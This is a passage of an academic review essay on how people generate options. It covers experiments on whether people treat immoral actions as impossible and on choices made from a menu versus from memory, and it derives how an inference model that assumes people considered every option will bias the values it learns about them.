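Lying or stealing would often solve a problem quickly, yet most people seem to solve their problems without considering either. If a learner watches somebody pass up a convenient lie, it matters whether that person rejected the lie or never thought of it. Psychologists have mostly studied this indirectly. They describe an action, ask whether it is possible, and compare the answers people give in about a second with those they give after thinking. People call many more immoral actions impossible when they have to answer quickly. The researchers conclude that people leave immoral actions out of the options they consider by default. The experimental result has held up well, but there is much less evidence for the conclusion about which options people generate.

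### A stranded driver and a 1.5-second limit

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, gave people short stories about somebody with a problem. In one, Josh is on his way to catch a flight when his car breaks down. In a blog post about the research, Phillips (2017) lists five things Josh might do: hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport to the airport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral), or sell the car in exchange for a ride (irrational). Participants judged 144 such actions. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long, with no upper limit.

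Accounts of the result give different numbers. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), people called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible when they had time to reflect, and as many as half when they were hurried. Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, puts the hurried figure at almost 40% and says that people rarely gave this answer after reflection. Phillips's figures combine immoral and irrational actions, and time pressure had a smaller effect on the irrational ones, which may explain part of the difference. The increase is large in both accounts. But even hurried people called immoral actions possible at least half the time, so these experiments don't justify setting $q$, the probability that an option comes to mind, to zero for every immoral option.

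Guessing can't explain the increase from 25% to 50%. It would do so only if every hurried answer were a random guess, and people would then also call ordinary actions, such as hailing a taxi, impossible half the time. But Phillips reports no real difference between hurried and reflective answers about ordinary actions.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked what somebody "could", "might" or "may" do. They also looked at judgements of whether a person was forced to act. We often say that somebody had no choice when the alternative was terrible, and Phillips reports that such judgements follow people's hurried sense of what is possible rather than their considered one. This suggests that the hurried answers aren't just accidental, but it doesn't show that they are about possibility. People who think an alternative is wrong could, for that reason alone, both call it impossible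 and say that somebody was forced to avoid it.

Phillips and Cushman think the habit of treating immoral actions as impossible is useful. Such actions are seldom good solutions, so ignoring them saves effort. Cushman also told the Harvard Gazette that admitting an action is possible might make it tempting.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) independently repeated the experiment in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers knew the results. They found the same effect, and it depended on how wrong the action was (killing a person versus torturing a child, for example). They also tried stories set in a war, where the rules permit killing combatants but not non-combatants. If people quickly work out what the situation permits, the setting should change which killings they call impossible, but it did not change their answers in the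 way the researchers expected.

One explanation is that hurried people rely on a stored verdict about killing in general, much as a cached value for steak doesn't account for a guest being vegetarian. They may also not know the rules of war well enough to apply them in a second. The first explanation would matter more for reward inference. Someone relying on stored verdicts might not consider smashing a stranger's car window even when a child is trapped inside, and a learner would then underestimate how much they cared about the child.

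### One verdict for several questions

In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) asked the reverse question, whether hurried moral judgements depend on what seems possible. They wrote 12 stories with 20 actions each and collected more than 100,000 moral judgements from 584 people. Each person answered one of five questions about the actions: whether they were morally acceptable, should be allowed, would meet with approval, would be okay to do, or should be done. Some people had 1.55 seconds for each action and others had as long as they wanted.

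In one story, Emily bakes a birthday cake for her son's class, where one child is allergic to nuts. Just before serving it, she realises that it contains nuts. For each kind of action, the table gives an example from this story and the effect of time pressure across all 12 stories.

| Kind of action | Something Emily could do | Change in "permissible" answers under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Serve ice cream instead | Slightly fewer |
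| Immoral | Lie that the cake is nut-free | No detectable change |
| Irrational | Postpone the party for a month | Fewer |
| Improbable | Discover a nut-free cake in the house | Fewer |
| Impossible | Zap the nuts from the cake | Fewer |

The most revealing result is that people in a hurry were more likely to judge improbable actions impermissible, even though there is nothing wrong with, for example, discovering a nut-free cake. In Acierno and colleagues' explanation, people do not treat finding the cake as possible by default, and an action has to be possible before it can be something Emily should do.

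They also measured how closely the five moral questions agreed. For each action, they calculated the share of people who said yes to each question, then correlated these shares across actions for each of the ten pairs of questions. Across all 240 actions, the average correlation was 0.97 when people answered in a hurry and 0.89 when they answered after reflection. Across the immoral actions alone, it was 0.83 in a hurry and 0.23 after reflection.

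A correlation of 0.23 means that how acceptable people find an immoral action only weakly predicts whether they think somebody should do it. This makes sense, since a person with time to think may decide that a white lie would be acceptable without thinking that anyone ought to tell it. With a correlation of 0.83, people rank the immoral actions in much the same order whichever question they read. Acierno and colleagues conclude that people start from a single default verdict and adapt it to the question only if they have time.

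The researchers then asked another 192 people whether each of the 240 actions was possible. Under time pressure, people again called more of the immoral and irrational actions impossible. Hurried judgements of possibility correlated with hurried moral judgements at between 0.68 and 0.80, and with reflective moral judgements at between 0.53 and 0.71.

Acierno and colleagues considered whether hurried people were answering at random or were more inclined to say no. Random answers would have lowered the correlations, but the correlations rose. A general tendency to say no would have affected every kind of action, but hurried people were more willing to call physically impossible actions possible. These are convincing replies to those two explanations, but they don't rule out a third, that hurried people misread the same actions in the same way. If a wicked action looks harmless at a glance,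 hurried people will approve of it whichever of the five questions they are answering, and the correlations would then rise without any shared default verdict.

A separate group rated all the actions and judged the immoral ones nearly as improbable as those written to be improbable. Some of the "impossible" answers for immoral actions could therefore reflect how rarely people do them, which would fit the evidence that people's sense of what is normal mixes what is common with what is ideal. However, Acierno and colleagues report that time pressure increased "impossible" answers for immoral and irrational actions, and they mention no such increase for improbable ones.

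Another problem is that ordinary people may not accept "ought implies can", the principle the researchers use to explain why possibility should affect moral judgement at all. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* reports a series of experiments in which people assigned moral duties to others regardless of whether those others could carry them out. Ability strongly affected whom they blamed, but not what they thought somebody was obliged to do. If people don't accept the principle, the link between hurried moral judgements and hurried possibility judgements needs another explanation. The simplest is that people in a hurry approve or disapprove of the action as a whole and give that as their answer to whatever question they are asked.

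### Children who say that nobody could cheat

Young children deny that immoral actions are possible even when they have plenty of time to answer. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman, 2025) describes a 2018 study in which Shtulman and Phillips questioned children aged 3 to 10. The younger ones said that people could not do about half of the forbidden things, such as lying to a parent or wearing pyjamas to school. In a study of children in the United States and Nepal, many said that a person who normally follows social rules could not choose to break them. Older American children no longer said this, but Nepalese children still did at age 11, the oldest in the study. What children learn from the people around them may therefore affect how long they give this answer.

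Researchers have also asked children whether such actions would take magic, since that question can't easily be interpreted as one about permission. Acierno and colleagues describe the 2018 study and an unpublished one by Phillips and Bloom as finding that children aged 3 to 5 think stealing would require magic, about as much as breaking a physical law would. Pabla and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 study, are more cautious. They point out that in most studies children said social violations needed magic no more often than expected by chance. Some children may also have meant that magic could make somebody steal, not that stealing is impossible without it.

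Pabla and colleagues suspected that a child who says nobody could cheat may mean only that nobody should, just as "You can't hit your sister" usually means that hitting her is forbidden. They therefore asked 159 children aged 4 to 7 about 12 events. They asked half of the children whether someone *could* do each thing in real life, and the others whether someone *had ever* done it. The immoral events were cheating in a game, breaking a plate on purpose, ripping somebody's drawing and tripping somebody up. The improbable ones included owning a pet peacock and eating pickle-flavoured ice cream.

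The two wordings produced similar answers. Four-year-olds mostly denied that the immoral events could happen or had ever happened, and children older than about six and a quarter mostly accepted both. In a second experiment, 61 children aged 5 to 7 judged whether a person's claim to have done each thing could be true. They accepted about half of the claims about immoral events and far fewer of those about improbable ones. Confusion over "could" is therefore unlikely to explain most of the denials.

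Reading "could" as "may" might still explain some of the children's answers. In the first experiment, children were somewhat more likely to say that an immoral event had happened than that it could happen. Anything that has happened must be possible, so this pattern makes sense only if some children took "could" to mean something other than "possible", such as "is allowed to". However, the difference just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.055$), and the researchers found no similar difference between "could happen" and "could be true".

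It is hard to draw conclusions about option generation from these results, because people can call an action impossible even if they have thought of it or done it. Pabla and colleagues point out that young children lie, cheat, steal and hit. Some of them must therefore have thought of doing these things, at least in the heat of the moment, yet children of the same age say that nobody could do them or ever has. The researchers suggest that children answer from a general belief such as "people cannot steal" without checking it against their memories. They propose asking "have you ever?" instead of "has someone ever?", which might prompt children to remember.

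### From "impossible" to "never thought of it"

In the possibility experiments, unlike the dinner and months studies, the researchers supply the action. A participant deciding whether Emily could lie about the cake already has the lie in mind, so the answer can't directly measure $q$. What it does measure depends on what the participant means by "impossible".

Participants who call Emily's lie impossible may mean that it isn't an option. Kalis and colleagues define an option as a candidate for action, and a person can picture Emily lying without treating the lie as a candidate. Time pressure would then reveal a filter that discards immoral actions after they come to mind. A learner that included the lie in its assumed option set would still go wrong, because the person never compared the lie with the alternatives. But the remedy would be different. Pointing at the dull pack of peanuts would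 help a shopper who had not seen it, whereas participants in these experiments had just read about the immoral action and still called it impossible. Participants who had time to reflect did so less often, so a reminder might work better if the person then stopped to think.

People in a hurry may instead be reporting a moral verdict, if they reach one before they can judge what is possible. *The Importance of Moral Construal* offers some support for this, since people took about 3.6 seconds to judge actions morally and about 3.9 seconds to judge the same actions on practical grounds. But both times are well over the 1.5-second limit, and judging an action on practical grounds is not the same as judging whether it is possible. The high correlations between hurried answers fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a default sense of possibility. If people give nearly the same hurried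 answer to six different questions, it is hard to tell which question they are answering. They may also be giving whichever answer makes them look decent.

The remaining explanation is that people misread "possible" as "permissible". Adults seem to do this occasionally even when they aren't hurried. In Acierno and colleagues' data, people told to reflect still called immoral actions impossible more than a quarter of the time, and Pabla and colleagues think some of them took the question to be about permission. Few adults can sincerely believe that lying about a cake is impossible. Time pressure might make this misreading more common. Researchers could check by asking hurried adults whether anybody has *ever* done such a thing, a question that can't be about permission. Pabla and colleagues suggest that adults might deny even that, but nobody seems to have tested this.

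A learner can infer something about the consideration set only under the "not an option" reading, and even that reading concerns what happens to an option after it has come to mind. Immoral options would be missing from the start only if people also applied the filter, or something like it, while they search. Phillips makes this further claim when describing the tendency as a shortcut by which people "only ever consider" options that are feasible and morally good. This hypothesis is reasonable because generating an option only to reject it would waste effort, but people in the dental-surgery study did think of foods they couldn't eat and then reject them.

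It is also unclear whether the results apply to a person's own choices, because participants judged what Josh or Emily could do. According to Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips and Cushman suspect that people use a morally constrained way of thinking about possibilities for their own actions and those of people close to them, and a less constrained one to anticipate harm from others. If so, experiments about strangers may understate how strongly people exclude immoral options in their own decisions.

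A made-up calculation shows what is at stake for a learner watching Emily. Suppose that an honest Emily would tell the lie 10% of the time if she considered it, and a dishonest Emily 60% of the time. The learner starts at even odds and sees her serve ice cream. If it assumes that she considered the lie, it becomes 69% confident that she is honest. If the lie comes to mind only 20% of the time, whichever Emily she is, the correct figure is 53%. The learner has given her credit for resisting a temptation that she probably never felt. (The calculation assumes that honest and dishonest people are equally likely to think of lying, which is doubtful, since failing to think of a lie may itself reflect a person's values.)

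### What a direct test would need

The alternative is to let people come up with the options themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues came close to a direct test in the last of their three studies of predicaments such as the friend trapped on a hike. In that study, 102 people rated how moral, normal, probable and rational each option they had listed was. All four ratings followed much the same pattern, falling from earlier options to later ones, so people tended to list the options they considered more moral first.

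This is the best evidence that immoral options come to mind less readily, but it is indirect. Because all four ratings fell together, morality may have had no influence of its own. Stealing medicine is immoral, but it is also risky and unusual, and any of these could explain why somebody thinks of it late. People may also think of stealing straight away but not want to type it as their first answer to a researcher.

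Material for a better test already exists. Dracheva and Phillips (2025), in *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space*, gave 134 people three minutes per story to list as many actions as they could, with extra pay for each one beyond the seventh. One of the six stories was about Josh and his broken-down car, and another was about Heinz, whose wife needs medicine that the couple can't afford. The Heinz story is a standard example in moral psychology because stealing the medicine is such an obvious solution. Dracheva and Phillips studied the time between answers and how much the answers differed in meaning, but not how moral they were. Researchers could now check whether the actions that hurried people call impossible are also the ones that people leave off their lists. To isolate the effect of morality, they would have to compare each immoral action with a permissible one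 that is about as common and would work about as well.

Good matches would be hard to find, and nobody knows how many immoral solutions there are for people to miss. Researchers could avoid both difficulties by borrowing the design of the months task. They could teach people a dozen ways of getting supplies in an invented game, make them equally rewarding and familiar, and describe a random half of them as theft. They would then present a new problem and ask which ways came to mind. If people thought of the thefts less often, morality would be the likely cause.

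Such an experiment would still rely on people admitting what they had thought of, and they have more reason to hide a theft than a disliked food. Anonymity and payment for every option would help, but a measure that doesn't depend on admission would be better. One such measure is how fast people recognise words, because they usually recognise a word faster if they have just been thinking about it. If people didn't report the thefts but recognised words for them unusually fast, they had probably thought of the thefts and either rejected them or kept quiet about them. If they recognised those words no faster than words unrelated to the game, the claim that they never thought of the thefts would be much stronger.

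*Risk preferences in option generation* found that people more inclined to take risks also think of more options that they themselves consider risky. A similar study could test whether people more comfortable with lying think of more lies. If they do, the learner can't use a single $q$ for lies, and the calculation about Emily would have to change, because her failure to think of the lie would be evidence of her honesty.

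Finally, researchers could vary what people are looking for. Mills and Phillips observe that most people asked to name crimes probably think of murder quickly, so people can call immoral acts to mind when a question requires it. An experiment could ask one group what Josh should do, a second what he could do, and a third what a ruthless person would do in his place. If only the third group thought of sneaking onto a bus, then whether people think of that option would depend on what they were looking for. A learner would then need to know what a person was trying to do before it could estimate which immoral options they had considered.

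## The same choice with and without a menu

Which options people think of matters to a learner only if it changes what they choose. If people mostly overlook options they would have rejected anyway, a learner could assume they had considered everything and still infer roughly the right values. Researchers can test this by letting some people choose from a list, asking others the same question without a list, and comparing the answers.

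### Favourites from a list and from memory

*Retrieval-constrained valuation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared choices made with and without a menu by 2,811 people in six categories: fruit, green vegetables, fish, salad dressings, fast-food chains and running-shoe brands. Participants imagined they were shopping and chose one item from a category. Some saw a menu of 12 to 14 common items, while others typed their choice into an empty box. There was no time limit. People choosing a fast-food chain or a shoe brand could win a $20 gift card for the one they chose, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

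McDonald's, apples and salmon were all chosen more often without a menu than from a menu that listed them. This shouldn't happen if people without a menu could think of every option. People whose favourite was on the menu would still choose it, and the rest would switch to something listed, so no listed item would become less popular.

A third group of 256 people listed as many members of a category as they could in 45 or 60 seconds. In all six categories, the items this group recalled more often tended to do better without a menu. This is probably because many people who typed "McDonald's" would have preferred another chain but didn't think of it.

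### From recalled sets to choices

Zhang and colleagues turned this explanation into a model. A person first recalls a set of options, then chooses from that set according to how much they value each one. The probability of choosing an option $c$ is therefore a sum over every set $S$ that the person might have recalled:

$$P(c) = \sum_{S} P(S)\, P(c \mid S), \qquad P(c \mid S) = \frac{\exp(v(c))}{\sum_{c' \in S} \exp(v(c'))} \ \text{ if } c \in S, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

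$P(S)$ is the probability that the person recalls exactly the options in $S$, and $v(c)$ is the value of option $c$. The formula on the right is Boltzmann-rational choice with $\beta$ set to 1 and the denominator summed over the consideration set. An option's generation probability $q$ is the total probability of the sets that contain it.

The researchers estimated the values from the choices people made with a menu, and $P(S)$ from the lists that the third group wrote. They treated recall as a random walk through a network of associations, much like the one Kolodny had sketched. The walk starts at the name of the category and moves from item to item, with probabilities based on how often one item followed another in people's lists. For example, someone who has just thought of Burger King might be likely to think of Wendy's next. No exact formula gives the probability of each set, so the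 researchers simulated 10,000 walks to approximate the sum.

They then predicted what people would choose without a menu. The test was demanding because they adjusted nothing to fit those choices, and the values, the recall probabilities and the choices without a menu each came from a different group of people. The table compares the model with five simpler or rival models. $R^2$ measures how well a model predicts the differences in popularity between items, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

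| Model | How a person without a menu chooses | Mean $R^2$ over six categories |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-constrained valuation | Recalls a set, then chooses from it by value | 0.94 |
| Value mixed with first thought | Sometimes chooses by value from everything, sometimes names the first item recalled | 0.77 |
| Value only | Chooses by value from everything | 0.69 |
| Value mixed with ease of recall | Sometimes chooses by value from everything, sometimes names an item just because it is easy to recall | 0.67 |
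| Memory only | Recalls a set, then chooses from it at random | 0.53 |
| Take the first | Names the first item recalled | 0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues' model predicted choices without a menu ($R^2$ = 0.94) about as well as menu choices predict each other. When they estimated values from half of the menu choices and used them to predict the other half, $R^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.98, so there is little room to improve on the model. The two mixed models did worse, even though each had an extra parameter that the researchers could fit to choices made without a menu. The model in which people take the first option they think of performed so unevenly across categories that, in at least one, it must have predicted worse than giving every item the same share.

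An $R^2$ based on a dozen or so items can be high just because the model predicts one very popular item well. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the most easily recalled item in each category, and again using only the items' ranks. Their model still did better both times.

They also tried limiting how many options a person could recall. People choosing a dinner report considering about four foods, so a limit of about four should have improved the predictions, but it made little consistent difference. Data on a whole group's choices may be too coarse to show how many options each person considered.

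### What a learner would conclude about McDonald's

The difference was especially large for fast food. When people chose without a menu, values alone predicted their choices with an $R^2$ of only 0.45, compared with 0.81 for memory alone and 0.96 for the combined model. A learner that watched people name a chain from memory and assumed they had considered every chain would overestimate how much they liked McDonald's.

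Suppose that 60% of people choose a small chain over McDonald's when they see both names. Without a menu, everyone thinks of McDonald's but only 40% think of the small chain. If 60% of them choose it, it gets 24% of the choices and McDonald's gets 76%. The learner concludes that people prefer McDonald's by about three to one, when they prefer the small chain by three to two.

Fast food, however, is an unfavourable case for such a learner. Across all six categories, values alone predicted better than memory alone, because people tend to recall things they like. The correlation between how easily people recalled an item and how much they valued it ranged from 0.42 to 0.84, depending on the category. Where the correlation is high, a learner that ignores memory will exaggerate the popularity of well-known items but get much of the ranking right. It will make larger errors where the correlation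 is low.

Subtracting a bonus from the score of each well-known option would not fix the learner's problem, because an option's gain without a menu depends on how well people remember it, how much they like it, and what else they forget. Among the shoe brands, people recalled Adidas nearly as often as Nike, but only Nike gained much when there was no menu. If people sometimes chose by value and sometimes just named a well-known brand, Nike should have gained less than Adidas, since it was already the more popular of the two. Zhang and colleagues' model explains the result because, when people forget a smaller brand, its would-be buyers divide among the brands they do remember in proportion to those brands' popularity, so most of them go to Nike.

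Brain scans of 28 people gave the model some further support. Areas associated with judging value, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, were more active when people chose without a menu than when they only listed options. Choosing without a menu also produced more activity in areas associated with searching memory than choosing from a menu did. Activity in the two kinds of area was more closely linked when there was no menu. These results are consistent with people recalling options and then evaluating them, but these areas do many other things, and the scans don't establish the order of the steps.

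### Whether a menu reveals what people want

The comparison uses choices from a menu to measure what people value, but the menu itself can influence choice. Seeing a chain's name may remind someone of a good meal there, or make an obscure brand look as normal as a famous one. People may also read only part of a 14-item list, so their consideration set can leave out some items even when the menu is in front of them. The values that Zhang and colleagues estimated are best understood as how attractive each item is to people who have just been reminded that it exists. These values are probably closer to what people want than choices from memory are, since the alternatives are at least in view, but they don't measure what people want directly.

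Real choices often fall between having a menu and having none. A hungry driver can see the signs along the road but has to remember the restaurant a mile away. To infer the driver's values from where they stop, a learner would have to know which options were visible and estimate which others came to mind.

Group data are a bigger limitation for reward inference, which usually aims to learn what one person values. Suppose 30% of people like one chain best and 30% think of it without a menu. If liking it and thinking of it are unrelated, only 9% of people do both, and most of the chain's fans name something else. If the same 30% do both, no fans overlook it, and the learner makes no mistake about them. Zhang and colleagues' model treats recall and liking as unrelated within a person. If fans were much more likely than other people to think of their favourite, the model should have predicted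 too few choices of obscure items. Its predictions were close to the actual percentages, so the overlap is probably modest in these categories. But the experiment can't identify which people overlooked something they would have preferred.

The recall data have a weakness too, because they came from people who were only listing things, and people may remember differently when choosing. Aka and Bhatia (2021), in *What I Like Is What I Remember*, tested this in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw 25 foods or possible gifts, one at a time. Some then typed whichever items came to mind. Others typed the items that came to mind while they decided what to eat the next day or what to give a friend. Both groups recalled about the same number of items, roughly ten foods or nine gifts.

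Participants then rated how desirable each item was. They recalled desirable items more often in both tasks, but desirability made a bigger difference when they were choosing, apparently because they recalled fewer of the items they didn't want. The evidence for this difference was much stronger for gifts than for foods. The difference may also be slightly inflated because participants rated the items after the tasks, and considering a scarf as a gift for a friend may lead someone to rate scarves more highly.

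If the difference is real, Zhang and colleagues' lists overstate how often people choosing without a menu think of things they dislike. This would hardly affect their predictions, because people seldom choose something they dislike even when they think of it. It matters more to a learner trying to interpret an option's absence, which would then be weak evidence of dislike. (The experiments with invented tools gave no sign that badness keeps options out of mind, but an unappealing gift may count as less good rather than bad.)

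### Good first ideas in chess and handball

Some people's early ideas are good enough that they lose little by overlooking the rest. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) asked handball players what they would do in a realistic game situation. Players who generated fewer options made better and more consistent decisions. The options they thought of first also tended to be the best, and a later account of the study reports that players chose their first option more than 60% of the time. Klein and colleagues similarly found in 1995 that the first moves skilled chess players considered tended to be strong.

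Chess is a useful test for reward inference because we already know the players want to win. If a club player misses a winning move, a learner that assumes the player considered every legal move has to infer some reluctance to win. We can tell that this conclusion is wrong, but a learner watching somebody choose a dinner or a career doesn't already know the person's goal, so it can't rule out the same kind of mistake.

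Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, recorded both the moves that 34 chess players thought of and the moves they chose. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list the candidates they had in mind, and four minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters rated the moves from 1 to 5 with the help of a chess program. Among the ten strongest players, all international masters or grandmasters, the first candidate was better than the second and third. The other 24 players showed no such pattern, though many of them listed too few moves for a good comparison.

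The masters listed 3.6 moves on average, compared with about 2.8 for the weakest group, although this difference was not statistically significant. Their good first ideas therefore did not come from considering fewer moves. They also did about as well in 15 seconds as they did after four minutes, while everyone else improved with more time.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 92 players of lower average strength and again found no reliable difference in quality between earlier and later moves. Players kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time. Higher-rated players tended to list more candidate moves, especially in positions that called for immediate tactics.

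A master's consideration set is therefore small compared with the number of legal moves but tends to include a good one. A learner that assumed the master had considered every move would seldom go badly wrong, since the master would have rejected most of the moves left out. The same assumption about a club player would be much riskier. However, this contrast between masters and other players comes from an experiment with ten people and four positions. Experts can also fail to think of good options, as experienced chess players and expert car mechanics did in earlier research described by Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) in *Option generation in decision making*.

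Experience alone doesn't make people's first ideas suit the situation, as the dental-surgery study showed with choices of dinner. But a chess master's training seems to bring to mind moves that are good in the current position, not just moves that are usually good.

### People who think of more

Fast-food chains and fruit are familiar categories whose members most people in a country know. Zhang and colleagues expect their model to work less well for looser requests, such as "make dinner", and for problems that people have to solve by combining several ideas. In these problems, the number of options people think of varies greatly from person to person.

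Del Missier and colleagues gave 141 students three such problems, about parking in a crowded city centre, raising money for a children's charity and saving energy at home. The students had six minutes to write down as many solutions as they could for each problem, then picked their best. They also took tests of memory, mental control and reasoning, and one that asked for unusual uses for a brick, a stable and a tyre. Students who were good at producing ideas in that last test came up with more solutions, and more varied ones, even after the researchers accounted for the other abilities. A model based only on recall would therefore leave out part of how people come up with options for problems like these.

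Students who generated more options had a better best option, but their options were worse on average. For example, somebody whose first two ideas are worth 7 and 6 has a best of 7 and an average of 6.5. If two more ideas are worth 8 and 3, the best rises to 8 and the average falls to 6. Part of this is arithmetic, since another idea can never make a person's best one worse. But the finding compares different people, and those with longer lists could have had poor ideas throughout.

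This helps to reconcile the findings on students and handball players. Extra options improve a decision if the person has time to recognise the best one. A player with seconds to act may instead pick a worse option than the first one they thought of.

Schweizer, Schmalenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations*, found something similar for originality. They gave 48 students 70 everyday situations, such as getting lost in a new city or starting a holiday on a tropical island, and eight seconds to think of things to do in each. Students who generated more options tended to have a more original best idea. Many of these situations have no single goal, so the researchers couldn't rate how good the options were for the person, and a learner watching someone start a holiday would have the same difficulty.

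The number of options a person thinks of seems to be a fairly stable trait. *The cognitive underpinnings of option generation in everyday life decision-making* tested 157 people and found that those who generated many options in one everyday situation tended to do so in others. Verbal fluency, working memory, the ability to produce ideas and mental speed all helped to predict how many options they generated. If two people have the same values, the one who thinks of more options will more often find and choose what they both want most. A learner that assumes both considered every option will infer that their values differ. Because the trait seems fairly stable, a learner could observe a person in one situation to estimate how much they are likely to overlook in another.

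Illness and injury can widen these differences. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who had trouble generating options for complex everyday problems. In the scans, this area was more active when people chose from memory than when they only listed things, which suggested that it helps people judge value. The patients' difficulties suggest that it may also help people come up with options, which would make sense if people use stored values to search for them.

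Alzheimer's disease disrupts brain areas that people use to search memory. Zhang and colleagues warn that tests offering a set of options may therefore miss some of patients' trouble with everyday decisions. Someone with the disease might choose sensibly from a breakfast menu but eat toast every morning at home because nothing else comes to mind. A learner trained only on the mornings at home would infer a strong preference for toast.

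## How a wrong option set distorts the inferred values

A learner that assumes people weighed every option will mistake how easily an option comes to mind for how much people want it. A simple model shows how large the mistake can be. A person draws $K$ candidates at random and then chooses among them by the Boltzmann rule. Each draw produces option $a$ with probability $q(a)$, so the generation probabilities here sum to 1 across all options. The same option can be drawn more than once, and an option drawn three times has three chances of being chosen.

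### Where the bias comes from

Let $u(a)$ be the true value of option $a$ to the person. The probability that the person ends up choosing $a$ is

$$P_K(a) = K\, q(a)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{e^{\beta u(a)} + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{\beta u(X_j)}}\right]$$

The first draw is $a$ with probability $q(a)$. The fraction is the chance that the person then picks that draw over the others, $X_2$ to $X_K$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this chance over the possible values of the others. The factor $K$ is there because any of the $K$ draws could be the one picked.

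With a single draw there is nothing to compare, so the fraction is 1 and $P_1(a) = q(a)$. The person's choices then reveal what comes to mind and nothing about what they value. As $K$ grows, each option's share of the draws settles towards its $q$, and the probability of choosing $a$ approaches

$$P(a) = \frac{q(a)\, e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b q(b)\, e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

The learner believes that the person weighed every option once, so it expects $P(a)$ to be proportional to $e^{\beta \hat u(a)}$, where $\hat u$ is the value it infers. With enough data it will match the observed frequencies, which means that $e^{\beta \hat u(a)}$ has to be proportional to $q(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

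$$\hat u(a) = u(a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log q(a) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is harmless because only differences in value affect choices. The middle term is the bias. At $\beta = 1$, if one option is ten times as likely to come to mind as another, its inferred value rises by 2.3 units relative to the other's, whatever their true values. The bias disappears only if every option is equally likely to come to mind.

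Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and B is truly better than A by 1 unit, but $q$ is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With many draws, A has a weight of 0.9 and B has a weight of $0.1 \times e$, or about 0.27, so the person chooses A 77% of the time. The learner infers that A is better by 1.2 units, which reverses the true order and is off by 2.2 units, or $\ln(0.9/0.1)$.

### How many draws, and whether repeats count

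People seldom consider many options, so the small-$K$ case matters. The table uses the same example. In the last column, the person discards repeats before choosing, so an option that comes up five times counts once.

| Draws | Repeats count: A chosen, and the learner's conclusion | Repeats discarded: A chosen, and the learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, A better by 2.2 | 90%, A better by 2.2 |
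| 2 | 86%, A better by 1.8 | 86%, A better by 1.8 |
| 5 | 81%, A better by 1.5 | 70%, A better by 0.9 |
| 10 | 79%, A better by 1.3 | 52%, A better by 0.1 |
| 50 | 77%, A better by 1.2 | 27%, B better by 1.0 |

The $\log q$ formula therefore understates the error for someone who considers only a few options. The error disappears once the consideration set includes every option, but only if the person discards repeats. If repeats count, the error persists because extra draws reproduce the same uneven mixture.

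Nobody knows which version is more accurate. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) reports limited evidence on whether people can draw the same option twice. It also considers a third possibility, that people compensate by giving less weight to options that come to mind easily. This would cancel the bias if there were enough draws. In the paper's simulations, however, agents that compensated generally earned less than agents that made the best of the distinct options they had drawn, so there is no obvious reason to expect people to make this correction for the learner's benefit.

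The formula also needs more draws to be accurate when people choose carefully. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same process for language models, where a computer draws several answers from a model and picks one according to its score. The paper proves that the gap between the $K$-draw probabilities and their limit shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the gap, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), is at most $\sinh^2(\beta/2)/K$. This bound is about $0.27/K$ at $\beta = 1$ but about $37/K$ at $\beta = 5$.

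A very careful chooser with few draws is therefore a separate case. Someone who always takes the best option they thought of will choose B unless all $K$ draws are A, which happens with probability $0.9^K$. With six draws or fewer, this probability is more than half, so they choose A more often than B. The learner then ranks A above B, even though this person always prefers B.

### The same formula without any forgetting

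Economists have arrived at the same expression from a different starting point. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe a person who knows that every option exists but not exactly how good each one is. An employer choosing among job candidates is in this position. Finding out more is costly, so the person decides how much to investigate and then takes whatever looks best. If information costs $\lambda$ per unit, the best strategy leads to choice probabilities of

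$$P_i = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the true payoff of option $i$, and $P_i^0$ is the probability of choosing it averaged over all the situations the person thought possible before investigating. This is the formula for many draws with $q$ replaced by $P^0$ and $\beta$ by $1/\lambda$. A learner that left out $P^0$ would overestimate the value of options that had looked promising from the start.

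Matějka and McKay contrast their theory with models in which people overlook options. In their theory, a person who knows that a red bus and a blue bus are equally fast ignores one of them. The weights also change with the stakes, because people investigate more when more depends on the answer, whereas nothing in the drawing model makes $q$ change with them. But somebody who always buys the same brand may have forgotten the others or may have sensibly judged that they weren't worth looking into. Both explanations add a logarithmic term to the inferred value, so if a model with such a term fits people's choices, that is not by itself evidence that they overlooked anything.

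### Habit counted twice

The experiments on dinners and months suggest that $q$ rises with cached value. One simple way to write this is to make $q(a)$ proportional to $e^{\gamma \hat V(a)}$, where $\hat V(a)$ is the cached value and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it affects what comes to mind. Substituting this into the bias gives

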